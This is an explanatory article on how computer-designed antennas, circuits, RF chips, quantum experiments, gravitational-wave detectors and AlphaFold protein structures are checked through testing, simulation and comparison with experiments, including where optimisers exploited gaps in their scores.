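| Standing wave ratio when receiving (7,209 MHz) | Below 1.5 |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |
| Mass | Below 165 g |

Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic equals that of an ideal antenna that sends circularly polarised waves equally in every direction, and every 3 decibels above that roughly doubles the power. The standing wave ratio shows how much of the signal reflects back where the antenna joins its cable. At a ratio of 1, nothing reflects back. At 1.2, about 0.8 percent of the power is lost, and at 1.5, 4 percent. Covering such a wide range of angles at two frequencies was the hard part.

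NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antenna by conventional methods. The laboratory produced a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound into a spiral. Mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain towards the horizon, and the laboratory aimed for that. Its helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement in the table, but the managers accepted it.

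### Evolving the wire

Lohn's team at NASA's Ames Research Center worked separately from the laboratory and used evolutionary algorithms, which start with random designs, score each one, and make new designs by combining and randomly altering the better ones. The team gave the antenna four identical arms, each a quarter-turn from the next, so the program had to design only one.

The researchers wrote two algorithms. The first represented each design as a program of drawing instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The instructions could branch, which made the wire branch too. The second algorithm did not allow the arm to branch, and represented a design as the coordinates of the points where the wire bent. An arm with four segments took twelve numbers.

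The branching algorithm scored a design by multiplying three numbers, with lower scores being better:

- The first came from the standing wave ratios. It rose steeply above the required values and stopped improving below 1.1, so the search had nothing to gain from going further.
- The second added up how far the gain fell short of 0.5 dBic, checking every 5 degrees.
- The third counted the directions in which the gain was below about 0 dBic.

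The non-branching algorithm looked only at gain. For each direction with less than 3 dBic, it added the square of the shortfall.

The team calculated these values with a standard simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. Simulating the whole satellite for every candidate antenna would have taken too long, so they modelled each one on an infinite flat sheet of metal. They later reanalysed the good designs on a sheet the size and shape of the satellite's top.

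The team also allowed for the difference between a simulated wire and a real one. They set the target at 0.5 dBic, above the required 0, to leave room for simulation errors. The branching algorithm simulated each design several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score, so a shape that worked only if someone bent it perfectly would score badly. Testing designs this way also tended to produce antennas that worked over a wider range of frequencies. According to SpaceNews, the computers needed about ten hours to produce the initial design.

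### Measurements, and a new orbit

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested a prototype of the branching one at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in an anechoic chamber whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections do not disturb the measurements. The branching antenna had a gain of 2 to 4 decibels over a wider range of angles than the helix and, unlike the helix, needed no phasing circuit. Designing and building the first prototype took about three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

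Lohn and colleagues describe the antenna as fully compliant, but the standing wave ratios they measured were slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the ratios would meet the limits once they corrected it, so for this one property their claim of compliance rested on a prediction.

The four-armed antenna never flew. While it was in flight qualification, NASA changed the launch arrangements and moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's signal, in directions from straight up to 40 degrees away. The four-armed antenna had almost no signal straight up, because sideways currents in opposite arms point in opposite directions and their waves cancel there. This had been acceptable before because the original requirements did not cover those angles.

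Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team switched to a single arm, which removed the cancellation, and ruled out branches because branched wires had been hard to build accurately. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so the team replaced the third part of the score with a penalty for uneven gain around the antenna. They also penalised large shortfalls in gain more heavily. At most angles the target was 2 dBic, and each decibel of shortfall counted once down to 0 dBic and three times below it. A gain of 1 dBic therefore received a penalty of 1, while a gain of −1 dBic received 2 + 3 = 5. The team then weighted each penalty by angle, giving the most weight to the original range of 40 to 80 degrees.

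Within a month the team had two new antennas designed, built and tested, according to NASA's summary *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Chamber tests at Goddard confirmed that the antenna chosen for the mission met the new requirements. The satellites later completed their planned 90 days of operation, and NASA shut them down on 30 June.

The comparison with the helix was striking. Because every satellite carried two antennas, engineers compared pairs of them on a full-size model of the spacecraft:

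| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

The laboratory had designed its helix for strong signals near the horizon, and the evolved antennas had a different target, so these figures do not show that evolution beats human engineers by that margin in general. The same team also evolved an antenna element for a planned NASA communications satellite, and Linden and colleagues report that its laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

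### Why nobody had to explain the bent wire

Linden and colleagues thought that an expert would probably not have produced the ST5 antenna, and nobody could give a simple reason for each of its bends. NASA did not need those reasons, because all the requirements concerned what the antenna did, such as how strongly it transmitted at certain angles, and engineers could measure this directly. The gain of such a small antenna also changes fairly smoothly with direction, so measurements a few degrees apart are unlikely to miss a large peak or dip.

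The physics was also well understood, since the simulator used the same equations of electromagnetism that engineers use for every other antenna. People knew what kind of object it was and how such objects fail, but they had no explanation for why this shape was better than similar ones.

That knowledge matters most in qualification testing, which checks whether hardware will survive its mission. *Testing of Antennas for Space* explains that an antenna has to withstand heavy loads during launch, and that large temperature changes can affect its performance in orbit. Engineers therefore shake the finished hardware, heat and cool it in a vacuum, and check its electrical performance, just as they do with a helix designed by a person. They still have to decide which conditions to test, and they can do this for a metal wire because they have long experience of what vibration, cold and vacuum do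 to metal.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

At the University of Sussex, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment. Thompson tested each candidate on a real chip instead of in simulation, so the search could use physical effects that nobody had thought of.

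The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. A digital designer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each wave lasts a hundred thousand times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

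The computer played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone and scored it on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The device that averaged the voltage reacted slightly differently to each tone, so a circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the formula until they scored zero. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, a circuit separated the tones without visible errors.

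Only 32 cells contributed to the circuit's behaviour. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) says that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them, but in Thompson's own account, fixing the output of one of these cells did severe damage, while fixing others caused only stray pulses or a short delay. "I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he told Davidson.

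Thompson then tested the circuit under other conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip at about 26 to 36 °C, as during evolution | No errors |
| Chip at 43.0 °C, next to a 60-watt light bulb | Output for the 10 kHz tone briefly dropped at times |
| Chip at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open | Output for the 1 kHz tone briefly rose at times |
| Tones above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz | Steady output at the right level |
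| Another corner of the same chip | Score about 7% lower |

The circuit had also deteriorated when Thompson loaded it onto another chip of the same model. Such chips are interchangeable for digital design, but they differ slightly in their electrical properties, and the circuit had come to depend on those of the chip it evolved on. The fault was easily repaired in the new corner, where another circuit from the final population was within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. A hundred more generations produced one that worked perfectly.

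The circuit handled many frequencies that were not used during its evolution, but it failed after a temperature change that any ordinary chip would tolerate. Nobody could have predicted these results from the original test. A measurement is good evidence only for the conditions in which it was made. To apply it to other conditions, people need a reason to think the differences will not matter, such as the proof that 13 lists can stand for all the inputs of a sorting program.

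The ST5 team scored antennas in a simulator that repeatedly altered the wire. Thompson scored his circuits without any such variation, apart from the weather's effects on the laboratory, but he planned to require later circuits to work on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

People disagreed about whether such testing could replace understanding. Inman Harvey, also at Sussex, asked Davidson who would guarantee a safety-critical part that nobody understood, and whom people could sue if it failed. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss chip researcher, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both agreed that thorough testing under all likely conditions would be enough. Marchal added that when a test reveals a problem, engineers can put it into the score and evolve a better circuit. The ST5 team did this after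 the orbit changed. But once a test becomes part of the score, the search can adapt to it, so engineers need new tests to find the next problem.

Thorough testing can also miss faults that appear only after months of operation, because no search can run each candidate that long. Later analysis of Thompson's circuit showed that its feedback loops settled into the same fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds every time the input signal went high. Because this reset the circuit each time, it was very unlikely to go slowly wrong by itself. The core of its timing mechanism was still unexplained, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked, but the partial explanation supported a conclusion about long-term behaviour that a short test could not.

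### Radio chips designed with neural networks

Thompson could try a new circuit every five seconds, but designers of high-frequency radio chips have to wait for a factory to make each one. They therefore have to run the search in simulation and manufacture only the best designs.

These chips contain small metal structures that guide signals from one part of a circuit to another. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they specify the behaviour they want, and a program looks for a shape that produces it. The shape can be a grid of pixels, each either metal or empty. A grid of just 16 by 16 pixels allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns. (Google's AlphaChip, whose results are in dispute, has a different task, which is to arrange large blocks on a chip.)

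Simulating the electromagnetic fields of one pattern is slow, so researchers train a neural network to predict the result. In 2024 Karahan and colleagues, in Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, published a general version of this approach for metal structures and complete integrated circuits. Newer work on automated design, such as *TACS-RF* (2026), cites it. The group has also designed amplifiers this way. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites an amplifier whose maximum output power stays within 3 decibels of its peak (at least half) from 30 to 94 GHz. It can also handle several frequency bands at once, at several gigabits per second. A later paper from the group presents amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz.

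*Alpha-RF* (2026) reports an even faster system, which took seconds to design filters as good as or better than those that took experienced engineers hours. It is fast because it uses a neural network in place of the full simulator. The network can add its own errors, since it imitates a simulator that itself only approximates the physics. A search through 10⁷⁷ patterns may well find one that the network rates too highly. A full simulation of the finished pattern can catch this mistake, but finding errors in the full simulation requires a measurement.

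Measurements can also go beyond a chip's inputs and outputs. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) cites another 2026 study that used deep learning to design pixelated filters, then characterised them by measuring their electric fields. Such measurements can show where the signal goes, even to someone who cannot tell from the pixels why the filter works.

### Quantum experiments that people built

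The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues have used computers to design whole experiments. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes their first program, Melvin. Melvin arranged lasers, crystals, mirrors and other optical parts at random, calculated what state the light would end up in, and reported any arrangement that produced the desired state. It also stored useful groups of parts and reused them in later designs.

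Melvin's best-known result was the first experimentally feasible method for making a high-dimensional Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger state. In such a state, three or more particles, each with more than two possible values, are entangled, meaning that one joint quantum state describes them all. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) reports that Melvin had led to a dozen new experiments in several laboratories.

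There was more reason to trust these designs before they were built than there is with an evolved circuit. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) explains that Melvin calculates quantum states symbolically, which rules out errors from rounding or a coarse grid. Building the experiment instead tests whether real crystals and detectors come close enough to the ideal ones in the calculation.

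Krenn's group needed days or even weeks to understand Melvin's designs, according to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*. The group therefore wrote a new program, Theseus, which draws an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes every line the experiment doesn't need. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that people can usually understand Theseus's designs immediately. In one case the group saw at once why a design worked and could extend it to more complicated states.

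Around 2021 Krenn's student Sören Arlt applied a related program, PyTheus, to entanglement swapping. The standard method, which Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, starts with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. Measuring B and C together leaves A and D entangled, although they have never interacted. PyTheus produced a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like this. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine for its article *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. A separate mathematical analysis by the group showed that it should work. In December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

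### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Nobody can build a gravitational-wave detector just to test a design. Each LIGO detector in the United States sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton. Construction began in 1994, and the first detection came more than 20 years later.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector designs. They began with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program could turn the grid into many different layouts by adjusting numbers such as transparency and distance. A 3-by-3 grid had up to 187 of these numbers. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

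The physicists compared the new designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, after a computer had optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal. This made the comparison fair in an important respect, because a design could beat Voyager only by having a better layout. The physicists report 50 designs that did, although their numbers for the separate signal types add up to 59. For signals from just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could detect these events about 4.1 times as far away, which is about 69 times the volume of space, so it could observe about 69 times as many of them.

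All this depends on the simulator and the score, and both caused problems. The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the physicists used fewer, the search produced designs that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. AlphaEvolve's search could exploit the same kind of gap when its scoring program tested a function only at selected points.

Thermal noise was a more serious problem. The mirrors' coatings vibrate slightly because they are warm, and the main search did not account for this. When the physicists calculated the thermal noise in their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between lightweight mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the vibration, and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design would still need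 better mirror coatings to show its full advantage at low frequencies.

The program could not have found this flaw, because its score did not include thermal noise. The physicists found it because they knew what the simulation left out, and such knowledge matters more when nobody can build the design and measure it.

They also tried to understand the designs. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team optimising LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the early results were "just a mess", with no symmetry or beauty. Even after the group simplified them, one design took months to understand. It sent light round an extra three-kilometre ring on the way to the detector. Adhikari's team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The link to an established theory is some evidence that the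 design is not just exploiting a fault in the simulator. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its builders had known about these ideas, which is much less than the simulated gains over Voyager.

Later work has made the search faster but still tests designs only in simulation. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to predict the simulator's results. Their program uses the network to propose designs, checks them with the slower simulator, and retrains the network on the results. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to improve the search method itself, and also evaluates every detector in a simulator. Its sensitivity formula includes quantum noise and two kinds of laser noise, but not thermal noise.

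## AlphaFold's protein structures against experiment

Living cells already make proteins, so biologists can check a predicted structure by measuring the real one, whereas nobody can yet build the computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors to test them. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. One form of the protein folding problem is to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids alone. Researchers had worked on it for more than 50 years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. Measuring one structure can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) estimated that experimenters had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins,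 out of billions with known sequences.

### A contest with secret answers

Since 1994 prediction methods have competed every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* and CASP's *Questions and Answers* describe how it works:

1. Experimenters who have measured a structure, or are about to, tell the organisers but publish nothing.
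2. The organisers release the protein's amino acid sequence.
3. Automatic servers usually have 72 hours to return a prediction, and human teams have two weeks. Each team can submit up to five models of the structure, and must estimate how accurate each part is.
4. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structure, without knowing who made them.

The secrecy covers papers, preprints, conference materials and entries in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. Assessors cannot compete in the category they judge.

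CASP's predictions are blind, so nobody can adjust a method until it gives the known answer, or drop the proteins that came out wrong. Alignment researchers imitate this design when they plant a hidden flaw in a model for auditors to find, but CASP's organisers can use naturally occurring structures instead of inventing the answers. The roughly 1,300 targets from the first sixteen rounds are all molecules that experimenters happened to be studying and managed to measure, so they are not a random sample of what cells contain.

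### How AlphaFold makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB). It first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one amino acid has to fit its neighbour.

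The network keeps a large table of information about each pair of amino acids and updates it many times. Some updates involve three amino acids at once. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so two entries limit the third. Another part of the network turns the table into positions for the atoms, and AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it.

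AlphaFold doesn't simulate the forces that fold a real protein, except in a final clean-up that removes impossible bond lengths without improving accuracy. People therefore couldn't judge its predictions by following a physical argument and had to compare them with measurements.

### The results of 2020

CASP's usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and compare the positions of the alpha carbons, one backbone atom in each amino acid. They find the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, then average the four. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85.

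In 2020 the best predictions had a median score above 90 for the first time. Jumper and colleagues report AlphaFold's own results as a typical distance between predicted and measured atoms, leaving out the worst 5 percent of each protein:

| Median error at CASP in 2020 | AlphaFold | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

These figures come from 87 domains, parts of a protein that fold into compact units. Read, Baker and colleagues point out in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that CASP scores domains separately when predictors get their relative positions wrong, and that some of AlphaFold's 2020 entries had large errors of this kind. Jumper and colleagues also tested 3,144 complete chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it. The median error was 1.46 Å, again excluding the worst 5 percent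 of atoms. With those atoms included, DeepMind's figure for recent structures was 2.3 Å. Most of each chain was therefore very accurate, but a small part could be far from where it should be.

### Structures that AlphaFold helped to solve

X-ray crystallography soon gave experimenters another kind of evidence. In this method, an X-ray beam passes through a crystal of the protein and makes a pattern of spots. Working out where the atoms are requires both the brightness of each spot and its phase, which describes how the waves line up, but the detector records only the brightness. One way to get approximate phases is to borrow them from a model of a similar protein, which works only if the model closely resembles the protein in the crystal.

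*AlphaFold two years on* lists cases in which every search model from the PDB had failed and an AlphaFold prediction succeeded. Some of the proteins had a fold nobody had seen before. A badly wrong prediction would normally have failed too, so each success is evidence that the prediction was close. Biologists also combined AlphaFold's predictions with electron microscope images to model the nuclear pore complex, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell.

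To check a structure that started from a prediction, crystallographers keep some of the measured diffraction spots out of the fitting, then calculate how well the finished model predicts them. The result is called free R, and lower values are better. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a process that alternates between prediction and fitting to the data. It can turn a sequence and a set of X-ray measurements into a structure largely automatically.

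Predicted structures can also help correct measured ones. At CASP in 2024, an assessor compared both with the original microscope data and was able to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

### CASP in 2024 and 2026

For single proteins, scores have hardly risen since 2022. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) conclude that most predictions are probably as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. The main remaining difficulty was size. Even the best prediction scored below 90 in 21 cases, only three of which came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

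Complexes of several proteins were harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Some groups were better at producing a good model than at recognising it. Their lead shrank when the assessors counted only each group's first-ranked model, which is the comparison that matters to someone who needs one answer.

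To make the 2026 round harder, CASP (2026) asked for large proteins, proteins with few known relatives, immune complexes, RNA and molecules with several shapes. Its call for targets gave experimenters a rule of thumb about AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version: "If it struggles, we want it." An average score from 2026 would therefore not be directly comparable with earlier ones, since a lower score could be due to harder targets.

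The results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their models. These placings show which method was best, but even the winner's predictions can differ greatly from the measured structures.

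By August 2026, Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph reported that month, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the system had largely done what the team built it to do and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

### Reading the confidence scores

Biologists cannot check AlphaFold's prediction against a protein's real structure if nobody has measured it, so AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. The main estimate, pLDDT, gives every amino acid a number from 0 to 100. It predicts another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which anyone can calculate once the real structure is known.

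*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains how the score is calculated. For pairs of atoms that are near each other in the real structure, the calculation finds the percentage of distances that the prediction preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four percentages. If an atom has ten such neighbours, and four of the distances are right to within 0.5 Å, seven to within 1 Å, nine to within 2 Å and all ten to within 4 Å, the score is the average of 40, 70, 90 and 100, or 75. During training, a small extra network learned to predict this score from the main network's internal data, using proteins whose real structures were available.

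DeepMind then had to find out whether the predictions of accuracy were themselves accurate. Jumper and colleagues compared them with the true scores for 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was:

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with an average pLDDT of 90 should therefore have a true score of about 88.6, and one with 70 should have about 68.6. The estimates were very close to the true scores on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so individual chains could be noticeably better or worse than estimated. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* repeated the comparison for more than 2.7 million individual amino acids.

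Users usually read pLDDT in four bands, which DeepMind labels "very high" (90 or more), "high" (70 to 90), "low" (50 to 70) and "very low" (below 50). A score of 90 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the position is right. The score also doesn't measure whether the protein's overall arrangement is right, because lDDT is calculated only from nearby atoms. If AlphaFold predicts two domains perfectly but puts one on the wrong side of the other, almost every amino acid can still have a high score.

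The second estimate, predicted aligned error (PAE), deals with this. For each pair of amino acids, it gives the expected error, in ångströms, in the second one's position when the predicted and real structures are aligned at the first. The values form a square chart. Suppose a protein has two domains, and PAE is about 2 Å for pairs inside the same domain but 25 Å for pairs in different ones. A user can then rely on the predicted shape of each domain, but not on how the two are arranged.

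In the 2024 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2's scores for its own models were better than outside methods at picking the most accurate of about 8,000 models of the same protein. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model picked using AlphaFold 2's scores was typically 0.02 worse than the best available, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. The scores are trustworthy because people have checked them against thousands of measured structures, and they are less trustworthy where such checks are missing.

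Researchers can calibrate AlphaFold's confidence scores afterwards. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted scores for the surfaces where molecules meet into probabilities that the predicted surface passes a quality threshold. They used isotonic calibration, which looks at how often predictions with a given score turned out to be good and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The probabilities depend on the examples used to fit the curve, so they may be wrong for an unusual kind of complex.

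### Terwilliger's comparison with 102 crystal structures

The structures in the PDB are models fitted to experimental data. A crystallography experiment produces a density map, which shows where the electrons are, and people or programs fit a model of the atoms into it. Parts of the map can be unclear, and the fitting can go wrong. Some researchers therefore suggested that where AlphaFold disagreed with a deposited model, AlphaFold might be right.

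In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions and the deposited models with experimental maps. They took 215 crystal structures from a six-month period beginning in December 2021, all solved by a method that crystallographers tend to use for difficult proteins. Without using any information from the deposited models, they calculated new maps from the original X-ray data with an automatic process that alternates between AlphaFold and fitting. They kept the 102 cases in which free R was 0.30 or lower. Because AlphaFold had helped to make the maps, any bias in them would have favoured its predictions.

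The deposited models fitted the maps much better than AlphaFold's original predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Part of the gap came from gentle bending across the whole protein, or from domains at slightly wrong angles. Smoothly distorting each prediction to bring it closer to the deposited model raised the correlation to 0.67, so most of the gap remained.

Proteins are flexible, and some disagreement is normal even between two good experiments. To measure how much, the team took 926 pairs of structures from the PDB in which the same protein had packed into crystals in two different ways:

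| Difference | AlphaFold and deposited model | Same protein in two crystal forms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between matching backbone atoms | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Change in the distance between atoms about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å out of place | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the map | 7% | 2% |

Side chains are the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone, and they do much of a protein's chemical work. The team attached each predicted side chain to the deposited backbone, so that a bend elsewhere in the protein would not be counted as a side-chain error. It also left out amino acids that touched a neighbouring molecule in the crystal and those with a pLDDT below 70. It counted a side chain as clearly wrong only if there was less than a 1 percent chance that it fitted the map as well as the deposited one. The true error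 rate is therefore probably between 7 and 20 percent.

In one protein, the map was strong where the deposited model placed one side chain (2.8 on a scale where the average is 0) and almost empty where AlphaFold placed it (0.1). The team repeated the analysis twice without amino acids whose backbones might have confused the comparison, and the figure was 7 percent each time. It was also 7 percent among the 733 amino acids that the original experimenters mentioned by name in their papers, so AlphaFold was no more reliable in the places that interested biologists most.

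The team then sorted the backbone errors by AlphaFold's confidence:

| pLDDT | Median error | More than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms, for comparison | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Predictions in higher confidence bands were more accurate, but even in the top band one amino acid in ten was badly out of place. These errors were in parts of proteins, so the figure does not mean that one protein in ten was wrong. Some of the 10 percent is probably natural flexibility, since 5 percent of atoms differ by as much between two crystals. Some comes from tilted domains, which pLDDT is not meant to detect. The rest are real local mistakes, and for side chains they occurred about as often as DeepMind's own calibration had suggested. DeepMind had not promised that "very high" confidence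 meant "correct", as some people assumed.

The sample also favored AlphaFold. In these proteins, 86 percent of amino acids had a pLDDT above 90. Across all human proteins, only 36 percent do, and 42 percent are below 70.

A user could not have found the mistakes by looking for strange geometry either, because the wrong parts looked just as plausible as the right ones. Crystallographers check whether the angles in a model are ones that real proteins normally have, and AlphaFold's predictions did slightly better on these checks than the deposited models. Only 0.2 percent of the side chains in the predictions had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5 percent in the deposited models.

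### Predictions as hypotheses

Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that biologists should treat AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A prediction is specific enough to suggest how a protein works and what an experiment should find. It can even help researchers determine the experimental structure that confirms or corrects it. But researchers still have to verify the details by experiment.

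This seems to conflict with the view of CASP's organisers that predictions have come about as close to experiment as they can. Much of the difference arises because the two groups measured different things. The strictest threshold in GDT_TS is 1 Å, so a prediction with every alpha carbon 0.9 Å out of place would score 100. The score also ignores side chains. And the organisers' figures describe the best prediction submitted for each target, which can be identified only after the structure has been measured, so a biologist with one prediction and no measurement can't count on the same accuracy.

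How much such errors matter depends on how the models are used. Paul Adams, one of Terwilliger's co-authors, told Berkeley Lab that the models are very useful for comparing proteins to study their evolution. Distantly related proteins can differ by 2 or 3 Å, so an error of 1 Å changes little. In designing a drug to fit a particular pocket, the same error could put a side chain in the drug's way. For that purpose, Adams thought that "there is no substitute for experimental data".

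### What a single predicted shape leaves out

AlphaFold 2 models only protein chains, but real proteins often hold metal ions, carry chemical attachments or bind small molecules called ligands, any of which can change their shape. The network sometimes predicts the right structure anyway. In 2020 it correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion it could not represent, presumably because it had learned from many proteins that contained zinc.

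Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold normally predicts only one. In 2024 CASP set ten targets with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one had a reasonably accurate model of a new shape. Another test concerned a flexible link of six amino acids between two domains. Each group could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how common each was, and the assessors compared the whole set with two kinds of laboratory measurement. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both. These predictions are also hard to judge, because a protein may adopt a shape that no experiment has recorded.

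AlphaFold also can't reliably show whether a mutation destabilizes a protein. Read and colleagues explain that a protein with one changed amino acid still fits the evolutionary patterns that AlphaFold relies on, even if the change would make the real protein unstable. AlphaFold may therefore predict the normal structure for a protein that couldn't maintain it. However, other programs can start from AlphaFold's structure and estimate a mutation's effect about as well as they could from an experimentally measured structure.

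Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still assigns positions to their atoms, often as long loops with very low pLDDT scores. These regions are usually missing from crystal structures, so comparisons with those structures provide little information about them. A low score may mean that the region is disordered or that AlphaFold has failed to predict a real structure, and users can't determine which from the score alone.

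### AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar targets

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to ligands, DNA and RNA. In 2024 CASP tested ligand predictions on 228 complexes that two drug companies had measured but not published. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every competing group. Its median error was just over 1 Å, but some large errors raised the mean to nearly 2 Å. Specialists usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error of no more than about 1 Å, which roughly half of the predictions achieved.

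These targets were fairly easy because the PDB already held structures of the same proteins with other ligands. The organisers cite a separate benchmark in which such methods were far less accurate on new kinds of complex. The organisers' test was blind, since nobody outside the companies had seen the answers, but it could not show how well the methods would do on such unfamiliar complexes.

Knowing where a ligand sits was also not enough to predict how tightly it binds. When groups ranked ligands by binding strength, the best result had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, meaning about 71 percent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent from guessing. The rankings did not improve after the organisers gave the groups the measured structures.

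AlphaFold was also weak on immune complexes. It gets much of its information from proteins that have evolved together, but an antibody has not evolved with the virus or other target it attaches to. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method but still scored poorly on three of the eight complexes. For RNA, neural networks did no better than traditional methods, and both did badly when no related structure was available. The most likely reason is a shortage of examples to learn from.

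Newer systems have narrowed some of these gaps. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced that its design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult benchmark of unfamiliar proteins and ligands.

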